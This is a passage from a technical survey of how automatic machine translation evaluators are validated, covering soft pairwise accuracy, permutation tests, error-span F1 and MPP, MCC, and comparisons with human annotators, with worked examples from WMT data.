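The last column covers pairs with a human p-value between 0.001 and 0.05, which leaves out both the near-ties and the obvious cases. The order of the evaluators changes slightly on these pairs, although Kocmi and colleagues conclude that outliers do not affect accuracy because the order stays the same. Prism-src, which doesn't use a reference, moves from 11th of 12 to 7th. COMET's lead over BLEU also doubles, from 8 points on all the significant pairs to 16 on the closer ones. Easy pairs make weak evaluators look more accurate, and a developer comparing two versions of a good system will mostly be judging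 hard pairs.

Past human evaluations can also favour an evaluator that helped choose which systems humans scored. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to annotators. On 161 pairs consisting of an older and a newer Microsoft model, BLEU agreed with the humans 99.4% of the time, the best result of any evaluator. On 246 pairs that set a Microsoft model against an outside system, the figure was 90.7%, compared with 98.4% for COMET. If BLEU wrongly rejected a good model, no human scored it, so that mistake is missing from the data. Kocmi and colleagues call this evidence indirect, since a sound conclusion would require scoring the rejected models too. They add that models that pass BLEU's screening may be easier for every evaluator to tell apart. Still, a company validating an evaluator on its own archive has reason to check how the systems in it were selected.

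### Soft pairwise accuracy

When two systems are about equally good, noise in the gold scores determines which one counts as better, and therefore whether pairwise accuracy counts the evaluator's ranking of them as correct. The statistic is also coarse, because 14 systems form 91 pairs and so allow only 92 possible values. In the English–German data from WMT 2022, 21 evaluators had only 11 distinct values among them, and five evaluators tied at 0.769.

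Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to deal with both problems. It compares how confident the humans and the evaluator are that one system is better:

SPA = (2 / (N(N − 1))) Σ (1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|)

The sum covers all pairs of systems. For each pair, pʰ is a p-value computed from the gold scores and pᵐ is one computed from the evaluator's scores. Both come from a one-tailed paired permutation test, which works like this for systems A and B:

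1. Compute the difference between A's mean score and B's.
2. For each segment, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two systems' scores, then recompute the difference.
3. Repeat step 2 many times (WMT uses 1,000).
4. The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one.

With three segments, we can list every possible shuffle. If A's scores minus B's are 4, 2 and −1, the actual total is 5. Swapping the two systems' scores on a segment changes the sign of its difference, so the eight possible totals are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. Two of them are at least 5, which gives a p-value of 0.25. A p-value near 0 is strong evidence that A is better, one near 1 is strong evidence that B is, and one of 0.5 means that the scores don't favor either system.

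Here is SPA for three systems, of which A and B are close and C is clearly worse:

| Pair | Human p | Evaluator's p | Same winner | Credit in SPA | Credit with the evaluator reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.01 | 0.03 | yes | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.60 | no | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 0.02 | 0.01 | yes | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Average | | | 2/3 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

Pairwise accuracy is 2/3 because the evaluator scores B slightly higher than A, while the humans score A slightly higher than B. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) hardly penalises this disagreement, since neither difference is clear.

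Reversing the evaluator's scores turns each of its p-values into 1 − p. SPA then falls from 0.92 to 0.36, not all the way to its complement, 0.08, because the undecided pair gets high credit in either direction. SPA would fall to its complement only if, for every pair, either the humans or the evaluator were completely certain. If the humans were undecided about most pairs, even a reversed evaluator could score above 0.5, so SPA is not a safe check on the direction of the scores.

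### What SPA rewards

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) gives an evaluator full credit for a pair of systems only if its p-value matches the one from the human scores. If the p-value is 0.45 for the human scores and 0.01 for the evaluator's, pairwise accuracy counts the pair as correct, but SPA gives 0.56. Thompson and colleagues intend this, since developers comparing two systems should consider whether the difference is significant as well as which system is ahead.

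But this is not always fair to the evaluator, because human p-values depend on how many segments people have annotated and how noisy their scores are. Suppose A really is better than B, but the human evaluation is too small to show it clearly (p = 0.20), while an evaluator with very little noise gives p = 0.001. The evaluator is right and would probably agree with a larger human evaluation, but it scores only 0.80. SPA therefore partly measures how closely the evaluator's uncertainty matches that of this particular group of annotators.

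The evidence for SPA is mostly about stability. On six MQM datasets from WMT 2022 and 2023, Thompson and colleagues found that leaving out some of the systems changed the ranking of evaluators less under SPA than under pairwise accuracy. With SPA, they also found 31% more significant differences between evaluators. These results don't show that SPA favours the right evaluators, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking. Outlier systems have limited influence on SPA because p-values lie between 0 and 1, though a terrible system still raises every competent evaluator's score somewhat because it is easy to rank below the others.

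WMT used Spearman's ρ until 2014, when it switched to Pearson's r so that small mistakes among similar systems would no longer count as much as large ones. Pairwise accuracy, which WMT used from 2021 to 2023, brought that problem back. WMT replaced it with SPA in 2024 and still used SPA in 2026. IWSLT also chose SPA for its 2026 speech translation track.

In practice, the two pairwise statistics often give nearly the same answer. Lavie and colleagues computed both for the 2025 evaluators with references available:

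| Evaluator | SPA | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.783 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.772 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.701 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.509 | 0.476 |

SPA and pairwise accuracy differed mainly in how finely they divided the evaluators. SPA produced 20 groups of statistically similar evaluators, while pairwise accuracy produced only 10. BERTScore was in the sixth group under SPA and the third under pairwise accuracy, although its score barely changed, so group numbers from different tables are not comparable.

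The sentinel's result also shows that an evaluator with no information about the systems gets an SPA of about 0.5. Its PDP would be zero, so the two measures can't be compared directly. In the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, COMET-22 has a PDP of 0.610 for segments and an SPA of 0.862 for systems. Without ties, doubling pairwise accuracy and subtracting 1 gives Kendall's τ, and doing the same to SPA gives 0.724. Agreement is still higher for systems, but by 0.114 instead of 0.252.

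### Averaging BLEU and chrF

The permutation test treats a system's score as the mean of its segment scores. This is wrong for BLEU and chrF, which add up matches over the whole test set before computing a score. A simplified evaluator that measures the share of output words found in the reference shows the difference:

| | 5-word segment | 50-word segment | Mean of the two shares | Share of all words |
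|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 matches | 10 matches | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| System B | 2 matches | 25 matches | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Averaging puts A ahead, while counting all the words together puts B ahead. Lavie and colleagues describe the averaging as technically incorrect but use it to save computation. It probably did little harm in 2025, since BLEU scored 0.770 on SPA and almost the same, 0.767, on pairwise accuracy, which needs no averaging. A developer with a small test set and segments of very different lengths can instead recompute the true score after every shuffle.

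### Is one evaluator better than another?

Two evaluators with SPAs of 0.79 and 0.77 may differ only by chance. Lavie and colleagues test this with PERM-BOTH, a permutation test that swaps scores between evaluators instead of between systems. Each shuffle exchanges the two evaluators' scores for translations picked at random from across the systems and segments, and both SPAs are then recomputed. If the evaluators use different scales, their scores must be standardised first. WMT checks the p-value after every 100 shuffles and stops early if it is below 0.02 or above 0.50.

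Testing every pair of evaluators produces some false positives. If 45 evaluators were all equally good, about 50 of the 990 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level.

WMT turns these p-values into ranks with a greedy procedure. It starts with the highest-scoring evaluator and works down the list, adding evaluators to the same group until one differs significantly from a member of that group. That evaluator starts the next group.

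The procedure can put nearly identical evaluators in different groups. In the English–German results for 2022 from Thompson and colleagues, YiSi-1 has an SPA of 0.714, SEScore 0.680 and BERTScore 0.679. SEScore is not significantly different from YiSi-1 (p = 0.15), so it joins YiSi-1 in the fifth group. BERTScore is significantly different from YiSi-1 (p = 0.01), so it starts the sixth. Yet SEScore and BERTScore are not significantly different from each other (p = 0.97). Someone choosing between two evaluators should use the p-value for that pair rather than the groups.

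### What a score difference means

A developer using an evaluator needs to know how large a score difference between two systems must be before humans would notice it. Lavie and colleagues estimated this from the 14 language pairs with references. For each pair of systems, they used a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the human scores differed significantly. They then fitted an isotonic regression, a curve that never falls, to predict the probability of a significant human difference from the evaluator's score difference. The cut-off is the smallest evaluator score difference at which this probability reaches 80%.

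They repeated the analysis with significance tests on the evaluator's own scores, which gives a second, much lower cut-off:

| Evaluator | 80% chance of a significant human difference | 80% chance that the evaluator's own difference is significant |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude 4 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

A gain of 1.5 BLEU will usually be statistically significant, but the chance that humans would find a significant difference is below 80%. The significance test only rules out luck in the choice of segments, so BLEU may still score the new system higher for a reason people don't care about.

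Earlier data show a similar pattern for BLEU. In the 2019 results, Mathur and colleagues found that when a BLEU difference was significant but under 3 points, humans saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. For BLEU differences of 3 to 5 points, the same was true of about a quarter. In the Microsoft data, BLEU scored the worse system higher in 203 pairs where humans saw a significant difference, by a median of 1.3 points.

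Testing the evaluator's score differences for statistical significance is still worthwhile. When Kocmi and colleagues ignored pairs of systems whose scores did not differ significantly, COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1% and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%. But an insignificant difference is poor evidence that two systems are equally good, because humans saw a significant difference in 17% of the pairs where COMET's difference was insignificant and in 27% of those where BLEU's was.

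The cut-offs don't transfer well. With the same prompt and scale, GPT-4.1 has a cut-off of 6.1 and Claude 4 has one of 3.7. The cut-offs also pool 14 language pairs and depend on how many segments people annotated, because a larger human evaluation would make smaller differences significant. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) instead relates score differences to pairwise accuracy, using a Microsoft-style collection far larger than any public one. Its thresholds use an easier criterion, since accuracy also counts agreement on pairs that humans can barely separate. Lavie and colleagues warn against substituting their cut-offs for significance tests or human evaluation.

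### Combining the evaluator with human scores

A developer who can afford some human annotation can combine it with automatic scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* uses a small set of human scores to remove the evaluator's bias. Suppose an evaluator scores two systems on 10,000 segments and puts A ahead of B by 3 points. On another 100 segments, scored by both the evaluator and people, A leads by 2.5 points in the evaluator's scores but only 1 point in the human scores. The evaluator seems to overrate A's lead by 1.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points.

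The full method multiplies the evaluator's differences by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If those differences are unrelated to the human ones, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human scores. Otherwise, the developer needs fewer human annotations for the same precision. The reduction depends on r, the correlation between the human and automatic score differences across segments. When many more segments have automatic scores than human ones, the number of human annotations needed falls by a fraction of about r², or about 36% for a correlation of 0.6. PPSR is the average of r² over all pairs of systems.

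This works only if the human-scored segments are a random sample of the texts that matter. The segments annotated for WMT 2025 are not a random sample of that year's full test set, because the organisers chose those on which the systems' translations differed most.

PPSR also ignores the sign of r. An evaluator with a correlation of −0.6 saves as much annotation as one with 0.6, because the weight becomes negative. This works when human scores are available to set the weight, but a developer who picked an evaluator by its PPSR and then used it without human scores could choose the worse system nearly every time.

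## Validating the error spans an evaluator marks

In the Bremen example, the expert marked one major error in translation C, the swapped platforms, which gave a score of −5. An evaluator that instead marks "Bremen" as a major error also gives −5. Pearson's r, pairwise accuracy and the other agreement statistics compare only scores, so they would count this as perfect agreement, even though the evaluator marked a correct word and missed the swapped platforms.

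A developer who needs only scores may not care whether an evaluator marks errors in the right places. But someone who shows the marks to a translator, or passes them to a program that corrects the text, needs to know whether the marks are accurately placed.

Good scores can come with badly placed marks. Guttmann and colleagues tested their small open models on three language pairs from WMT25. The scores from one of them, Qwen3, had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.83 with the human scores, while two human annotators reached only 0.71 with each other. For error marks, the order was reversed: on a scale where 100% is a perfect match, Qwen3 reached 3–10% and a second annotator 31–37%. (The comparison of scores flatters Qwen3 a little, because its gold scores were the average of both annotators, which is less noisy than either alone.)

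### Character-level F1

*Precision* (P) is the share of the evaluator's marks that are correct, and *recall* (R) is the share of the gold marks that the evaluator found. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues computed these shares by counting characters. A character that both the evaluator and the annotator marked earns 1 point if the severities match and half a point if they don't. If T is the total number of points, E the number of characters in the evaluator's spans and G the number in the gold spans, then:

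P = T / E, R = T / G, F1 = 2T / (E + G)

Characters inside two overlapping marks count twice. In translation C, the gold span is "platform 4, not from platform 7", a major error of 31 characters. If an evaluator marks the 15 characters of "from platform 4", the two spans share the 10 characters of "platform 4".

| Evaluator's severity | Points | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
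| Minor | 5 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

These figures are low for an evaluator that found the only error in the sentence, and a translator who saw the mark would probably spot the problem at once. Marking the whole 70-character sentence as a major error would give a higher F1, 0.61, but would help the translator less.

Before computing F1, a developer has to turn the evaluator's list of errors into character positions. LLM judges usually quote the faulty words, but a quoted "the" may occur five times in a paragraph. GemSpanEval, Google's error-marking model, adds neighbouring words until the quotation is unique. Some quotations don't occur in the translation. When Guttmann and colleagues removed these quotations and any repeated marks, Qwen3 lost half of its marks for Czech–German.

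### Long spans, empty lists and omissions

Counting characters gives long errors more weight than short ones, although MQM scores don't depend on the length of a span. Suppose a translation has a clumsy 59-character clause (a minor error) and one wrong digit (a major error). An evaluator that marks only the clause gets an F1 of 0.99, while one that marks only the digit gets 0.03.

If neither the annotator nor the evaluator marks an error in a segment, precision and recall are both undefined (0 divided by 0). *Micro-averaging* mostly avoids this problem by adding up the counts for the whole test set before computing a single F1. *Macro-averaging* computes an F1 for each segment and averages the results, so it needs a rule for these segments. The usual rule gives an F1 of 1 if neither the annotator nor the evaluator marks anything, and 0 if only one of them does.

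If a segment with no errors and no marks gets a perfect score, an evaluator that never marks anything gets a macro-F1 equal to the share of error-free segments. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much this matters by randomly deleting marks made by four LLM judges. As they deleted more marks, the macro-F1 rose and the micro-F1 fell.

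Omissions have no span in the translation because the missing words aren't there to mark. Guttmann and colleagues asked their models to report omissions but had to leave them out of the F1 score. WMT (2026) gave evaluators a separate field for reporting a minor omission, a major one or none. But its definition of the main score mentions only spans, so anyone who cares about missing text should test for it separately.

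### Matching whole errors

Perrella and colleagues propose a measure that counts errors instead of characters, "match with partial overlap and partial credit" (MPP). WMT adopted it for 2026 with added severity weights. It works as follows:

1. Pair the evaluator's spans with gold spans that they overlap by at least one character. Each span can belong to only one pair, and the software picks the pairing that gives the highest F1.
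2. For each pair, divide the number of shared characters by the length of the evaluator's span to get its precision, and by the length of the gold span to get its recall. Unpaired spans get 0.
3. Average the precision over all the evaluator's spans in the test set, and the recall over all the gold spans.
4. Compute F1 from the two averages.

WMT's version weights a minor error at 0.25 and a major error at 1 in these averages. A pair with different severities gets reduced credit. The weights also fix a fault in the half-point rule, which penalizes a false minor mark as much as a false major mark of the same length.

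In the example with the clumsy clause and the wrong digit, both evaluators have perfect precision. With equal weights, both also have a recall of 0.5, because each finds one of the two errors. With WMT's weights, the clause counts for 0.25 and the digit for 1, so the evaluator that finds the clause has a recall of 0.2 and the one that finds the digit has a recall of 0.8.

| Evaluator marks | Character-level F1 | MPP, equal weights | MPP, WMT26 weights |
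|---|---|---|---|
| only the clumsy clause | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| only the wrong digit | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

One-to-one pairing also penalizes an evaluator for splitting one error into many. If an evaluator marked each of the 31 characters of the platform error separately, its character-level F1 would be 1, even though the MQM penalty would be 155 points instead of 5. Its MPP would be 0.03, because only one of the 31 marks could be paired.

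Perrella and colleagues compared MPP with two simpler measures. *Exact match* gives credit only if both ends of the span are right, which is harsh because experts often disagree about boundaries. *Partial match* gives full credit for any overlap. To test the measures, they gradually lengthened the LLM judges' spans, making them less precise. Exact match fell almost to zero after a small extension, MPP declined, and partial match rose.

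MPP doesn't completely remove the advantage of long spans. With one gold span and one mark of the same severity, it gives the same result as character-level F1, so marking the whole Bremen sentence still scores higher than marking "from platform 4". *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in Arabic dialect translations, similarly reports that widening the system's spans raised its score by 0.0090 on a measure based partly on character overlap and by 0.0019 on MPP.

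*Beyond Prompts* (2026) still uses partial match as its main measure, with MPP as a check, along with a third method in which GPT-5.4 decides which marks describe the same error. Partial match measures more directly whether the evaluator noticed the error, and it seems reasonable if the evaluators being compared mark spans of similar length.

The choice of measure can completely change the ranking. Perrella and colleagues ranked 13 evaluators on the two WMT25 language pairs with MQM annotations. These are some of the ranks:

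| Evaluator | Exact match | Partial match | MPP | WMT25 measure | MPP, macro-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| AIP (second entry) | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| AutoLQA-4.1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

All the columns except the last use micro-averaging. AutoLQA-4.1 found only about 6% of the errors as measured by MPP and ranked last, but it ranked first under macro-averaging.

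### Results from WMT25

Three teams took part in the WMT25 task on error spans, and all of them used large language models. AIP prompted OpenAI's reasoning models to put numbered tags around errors, AutoLQA fine-tuned GPT models, and GemSpanEval fine-tuned Gemma 3 on past WMT annotations. The organisers added two sizes of xCOMET as baselines. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, they also scored a second set of human annotations against the first. These are the averages over those 14 pairs, in per cent:

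| Annotator or main entry | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotation | 40.0 | 67.5 |
| GemSpanEval | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| AIP | 11.7 | 30.9 |
| AutoLQA | 8.6 | 15.9 |

Lavie and colleagues give higher human averages, 47.5 and 71.6, but these don't match the scores for the 14 language pairs in their tables. Counting the two pairs without a second annotation as 100% gives exactly the published averages. The gap between humans and evaluators is still large, though smaller than those averages suggest. Perrella and colleagues warn that the same person may have made both annotations of some translations, so the gap may be even smaller.

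AIP's lead in macro-F1 is weak evidence that it finds errors well. On average across these 14 pairs, about 62% of translations had no marked errors. If WMT followed the usual convention of giving a full score when both error lists are empty, an evaluator that marked nothing would have had a macro-F1 of about 62%, twice AIP's. The second human annotation for English–Japanese suggests that WMT did follow it, since its macro-F1 was 64% and its micro-F1 only 12%.

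The precision and recall columns in Lavie and colleagues' main table are probably swapped, which would reverse their conclusion that AIP marked too much and the other evaluators too little. Perrella and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the two MQM language pairs, with a precision of 35% and a recall of 10% for AIP, against 17% and 25% for GemSpanEval. *In the Blind* (2026) likewise found that xCOMET marks too much. On 542 WMT25 documents, xCOMET marked 46% of the human spans, but only 20% of its own marks fell on one. Swapped columns would leave F1 unchanged, but they would lead a developer who wanted few false alarms to pick the wrong evaluator.

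The second annotation's micro-F1 varied widely between languages, from 12% for English–Japanese to 93% for English–Maasai. Annotators often marked entire Maasai translations as wrong, and when two annotators both do this, their spans match on nearly every character. The best evaluator reached 35% for Maasai. For Japanese, AIP reached 10%, close to the second annotation's 12%. AIP's low score for Japanese is weak evidence that it performs poorly, because the two annotations overlap so little that there isn't much reason to trust the gold spans.

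A better comparison with humans comes from older MQM data, in which three different people annotated each translation. Perrella and colleagues used one set of annotations as the gold standard and scored the other two alongside four LLM judges. The figures are micro-averaged MPP, in per cent:

| Test set | Human annotators | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6 and 41.3 | 31.1 |
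| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 29.9 |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 32.4 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | 40.0 |

The judges were clearly behind the humans for English–German and about level with them for the other two pairs. But when researchers compared *scores* on the same data, evaluators consistently matched or beat the human annotators. Perrella and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a false mark and a missed error can cancel out, as in the Bremen example.

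### Missing gold spans

An evaluator can also lose precision by finding real errors that the annotator missed. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA marks with marks from its own, more thorough protocol. The new marks covered 90% of the errors in WMT's annotations, while WMT's marks covered only 21% of the new ones. Some of the extra marks may be matters of taste, but probably not most of them, since annotators add many errors when they review MQM marks.

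Sparse gold spans probably also help explain why the WMT25 entries and baselines averaged 22% precision on the MQM pairs but only 10% on the ESA pairs, although the languages differ too. A developer can estimate the effect by asking an expert to check about a hundred of the evaluator's unmatched marks, mixed with human marks so that the expert doesn't know which are which. If a third of the unmatched marks are real errors, the true precision is much higher than the measured one.

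### Is the segment free of errors?

For many uses, whether a segment contains an error matters more than where the error is. WMT (2026) has a task of detecting error-free segments, in which evaluators may not use a reference. A segment counts as error-free if the annotator marked no errors and gave it a score of at least 85. The score threshold is useful because ESA annotators sometimes lower the score without marking an error.

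Plain accuracy is misleading here if most segments are of one kind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 segments are error-free and the other 900 contain errors. The table compares three evaluators, where "passing" a segment means calling it error-free:

| Evaluator | Error-free segments passed | Faulty segments passed | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes nothing | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% | 0 |
| X | 60 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 90% | 0.49 |
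| Y | 20 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 92% | 0.43 |

The first evaluator is useless but as accurate as X. WMT therefore ranks evaluators by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the error-free segments that the evaluator passes and blocks, and FP and TN count the faulty segments that it passes and blocks. For X, MCC is (60 × 840 − 60 × 40) / √(120 × 100 × 900 × 880), or 0.49. MCC is Pearson's r computed on labels of 0 and 1, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and changes sign if the evaluator's labels are swapped. If an evaluator gives every segment the same label, the formula becomes 0/0, and MCC is set to 0 by convention.

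MCC doesn't account for which mistake is worse. X has the higher MCC, but half the segments it passes contain errors. Someone who publishes translations without a human check should prefer Y, which passes few segments but no faulty ones. WMT planned to report precision and recall as well, and for this use precision matters most.

An evaluator that gives scores needs a cut-off for this task, and the MCC may depend heavily on it. Garland and Berger compared two evaluators that separated good and bad translations about equally well. One reached a slightly higher maximum MCC, but the other's MCC stayed near its maximum over a wider range of cut-offs. They preferred the wider range for WMT26 because a cut-off chosen on old annotations might not suit the new contrastive ones. This preference is sensible for anyone whose texts or annotators may change.

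Evaluators that list errors need no cut-off, since WMT treats an empty list as "error-free", but a single false mark costs a good segment that label. If an evaluator has an independent 10% chance of wrongly marking an error in each correct sentence, it will pass only about 35% of error-free ten-sentence paragraphs. Marks after the first don't change the label. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, adding a check for consistent names and terms changed 10.1% of the segment scores but only 0.7% of the labels.

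## Checking what a correlation means

An evaluator's agreement with the gold scores depends on the annotators, translations and systems in the test, as well as on the evaluator. A PDP of 0.45 may be close to the best achievable on one test set and mediocre on another.

### Scoring a second annotator

The simplest check is to compute the same statistic for a second expert's scores, against the same gold scores. An evaluator's correlation of 0.45 looks good if the second expert reaches 0.50, but not if the expert reaches 0.90.

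Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, did this for seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024. One set of MQM annotations served as the gold standard, and the other human annotations competed with the automatic evaluators. The comparison used only segments for which no annotator had contributed to more than one set of scores, because people tend to agree with themselves. These are some of the results, with the group of statistically similar evaluators in brackets:

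| Test set | Scores from | SPA | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | another MQM annotation | 0.965 (1) | 0.589 (1) |
| | BLEURT-20 | 0.855 (2) | 0.517 (3) |
| English–German, 2022 | another MQM annotation | 0.926 (1) | 0.611 (1) |
| | MetricX-23-QE | 0.949 (1) | 0.576 (3) |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | another MQM annotation | 0.955 (1) | 0.517 (5) |
| | XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.912 (2) | 0.546 (1) |
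| English–Spanish, 2024 | an ESA annotation | 0.801 (2) | 0.638 (8) |
| | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.861 (1) | 0.672 (4) |

In 2020, the best human annotations clearly outperformed BLEURT-20, a trained metric. In the later test sets, automatic evaluators often matched or beat the humans, especially on single segments.

Proietti and colleagues still think, with good reason, that it is too early to claim human parity. Calibrated accuracy favours evaluators with continuous scores, and human scores are discrete. The 2023 English–German comparison has only 145 segments, and most of its human annotations fall into the same system-level group as BLEU, which suggests either poor annotation or too little data. In the Spanish test, the sentinel given only the translation did as well as the ESA annotators at the system level and better at the segment level. Perhaps the translations differed mainly in fluency,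 in which case the test was too easy to show what a careful human adds.

The choice of statistic can greatly affect how evaluators rank. Repeat annotations of the 2023 English–German data ranked 5th and 8th under acc_eq but 1st and 2nd under PDP. DiIanni and Deutsch report PDPs of 0.568 and 0.548 for these annotations, compared with 0.501 for the best automatic evaluator. Under acc_eq, the best automatic evaluator scored only 0.018 higher than the better annotation. For Chinese–English, XCOMET-Ensemble came first under both statistics.

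Someone who prefers PDP because it ranks people highly can't use it to show that people are better, since that would be circular.

### Can an evaluator be better than the annotator?

An evaluator can correlate with the gold scores more strongly than a second annotator does without anything being wrong, even though the second annotator's agreement is often called a ceiling. Suppose each annotator's score is the true quality of the translation plus independent noise, and two annotators correlate at 0.50. Each of them then correlates with true quality at √0.50, or 0.71. An evaluator that correlates with true quality at 0.80 would correlate with the first annotator's gold scores at 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57. This is higher than the second annotator's 0.50 because the evaluator tracks true quality more closely. A perfect evaluator would reach only 0.71.

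Correlation with the gold scores can overstate an evaluator's quality when its errors are not independent of the gold annotator's. If the gold annotator always penalises long sentences, an evaluator trained on that person's earlier work may learn to do the same. Such an evaluator might correlate at 0.60 with true quality and at 0.40 with the gold annotator's personal habits. In the same setting, its r with the gold scores would be (0.60 + 0.40) × 0.71 = 0.71, far above the second annotator's 0.50, even though it judges quality less accurately than either annotator.

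A high correlation may reflect how closely an evaluator has been fitted to particular raters or their scoring protocol. Proietti and colleagues cite earlier work that achieved exceptionally high agreement by optimising an evaluator to match the raters. They also note that a human using another protocol, such as ESA, may rank below an evaluator simply because the evaluator has learned how MQM scores are distributed.

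One way to find out is to collect pairs of translations on which the evaluator and the second annotator disagree, and ask a new expert which translation in each pair is better. The expert shouldn't know which translation each one preferred, and shouldn't have worked on the gold standard or the evaluator's training data. If the new expert usually agrees with the evaluator, the high rank is probably real.

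Comparing an evaluator with human annotators is also unfair if the gold scores include the annotators' own judgements. Tencent compared its evaluator, TransRubric, with ten human annotators on 651 Chinese–English and English–Chinese translations. The gold score was the average of the ten annotators' scores after experts had revised them, and *Hy-MT3* acknowledges that this may favour the humans. If the scores had not been revised and every pair of annotators correlated at 0.50, each annotator would correlate at 0.74 with the average of all ten but at only 0.67 with the average of the other nine. Comparing each annotator with the average of the other nine removes this advantage, provided the evaluator is compared with the same averages.

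With only three annotators, the effect is larger. *FiRE* (2026), a translation benchmark based on pairwise judgements, uses the majority vote of three annotators as its gold label but also reports evaluators' agreement with each annotator. For one group of comparisons, the evaluator MT-Ranker-XXL agreed with the three annotators on 61.2%, 59.4% and 59.4% of pairs. Because these figures are similar, the result probably doesn't depend on one unusual annotator, though all three could share a bias.

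### When all the translations are good

A correlation can also fall because the translations are too similar in quality. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, tested this on the 2023 English–German data. They compared Spearman correlations across all sources, within each source, and within sources whose translations had no major errors. They repeatedly drew random subsets for the first two to keep the sample sizes equal.

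| Evaluator | All sources pooled | Within each source | Within sources with only good translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| chrF | 0.227 | 0.267 | 0.136 |

The fall from the second column of figures to the third does not by itself show that the evaluators make larger mistakes on good translations. If an evaluator's errors stay the same size but the spread of the gold scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, Pearson's r becomes:

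r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes a linear relationship between the evaluator's scores and the gold scores. If r is 0.60 and the spread of the gold scores shrinks to a third of the original, r′ is 0.24. The evaluator is as precise as before, but the correlation is lower because the gold scores vary less.

The formula can't explain the whole table, however. COMET's fall from 0.461 to 0.202 would require a u of about 0.40. The same restriction should bring GEMBA-MQM down to about 0.20, but its correlation is 0.368. This is only a rough calculation, since the figures are rank correlations with many ties, but GEMBA-MQM does seem to keep more of its ability to separate good translations from slightly better ones. (If sources to which it gave identical scores dropped out of the average, that would flatter it.)

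A developer can compute the second annotator's agreement on the same good translations. If it falls as much as the evaluator's, the cause is probably the narrow range of scores or disagreement among experts about the remaining differences. A separate annotation is a safer basis for choosing which translations count as good. Choosing them by their gold scores removes real differences but keeps those that come from annotators' inconsistency about minor errors.

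Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether evaluators give error-free translations top scores. They rescaled the scores so that the maximum was 1, and counted 0.99 or higher as valid for an error-free translation. Nine of the 15 evaluators, including COMET and BLEURT, didn't give these translations valid scores. GEMBA-MQM had the highest F1 for identifying error-free translations.

The test was strict enough to fail an evaluator that gives every flawless translation 0.92 and everything else less than 0.90, even though a cut-off of 0.91 would separate the two groups perfectly. The result shows that a score of 0.92 can't be read as "92% correct", but it is weaker evidence about whether the evaluator can recognise good translations.

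The evaluators are also old, all dating from 2023 or earlier. WMT's 2026 task on error-free segments lets participants set their own cut-offs, which is a better test of the ability people need. Another approach is to show the evaluator two translations at once. Proietti (2026), in *Towards better measurement of progress in machine translation*, reports that this improves accuracy on high-quality outputs, much as contrastive annotation helps people. This kind of evaluator can choose between two good translations, but its choice doesn't show whether either is good enough to publish.

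### Catastrophic translations

At the other end of the scale are translations that are completely unusable. Lavie and colleagues defined a translation as catastrophic if its first ESA score was below 10, and tested whether evaluators and the second annotator could identify such translations in six language pairs. For each evaluator and language pair, they chose the cut-off with the highest F1. These are the results, in per cent:

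| Translation from English into | Second annotator | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | chrF | Source-only sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 84 | 77 | 80 | 76 |
| Serbian | 86 | 74 | 73 | 17 | 8 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 39 | 61 | 36 | 18 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 54 | 49 | 41 | 26 |
| Estonian | 24 | 23 | 19 | 17 | 14 |
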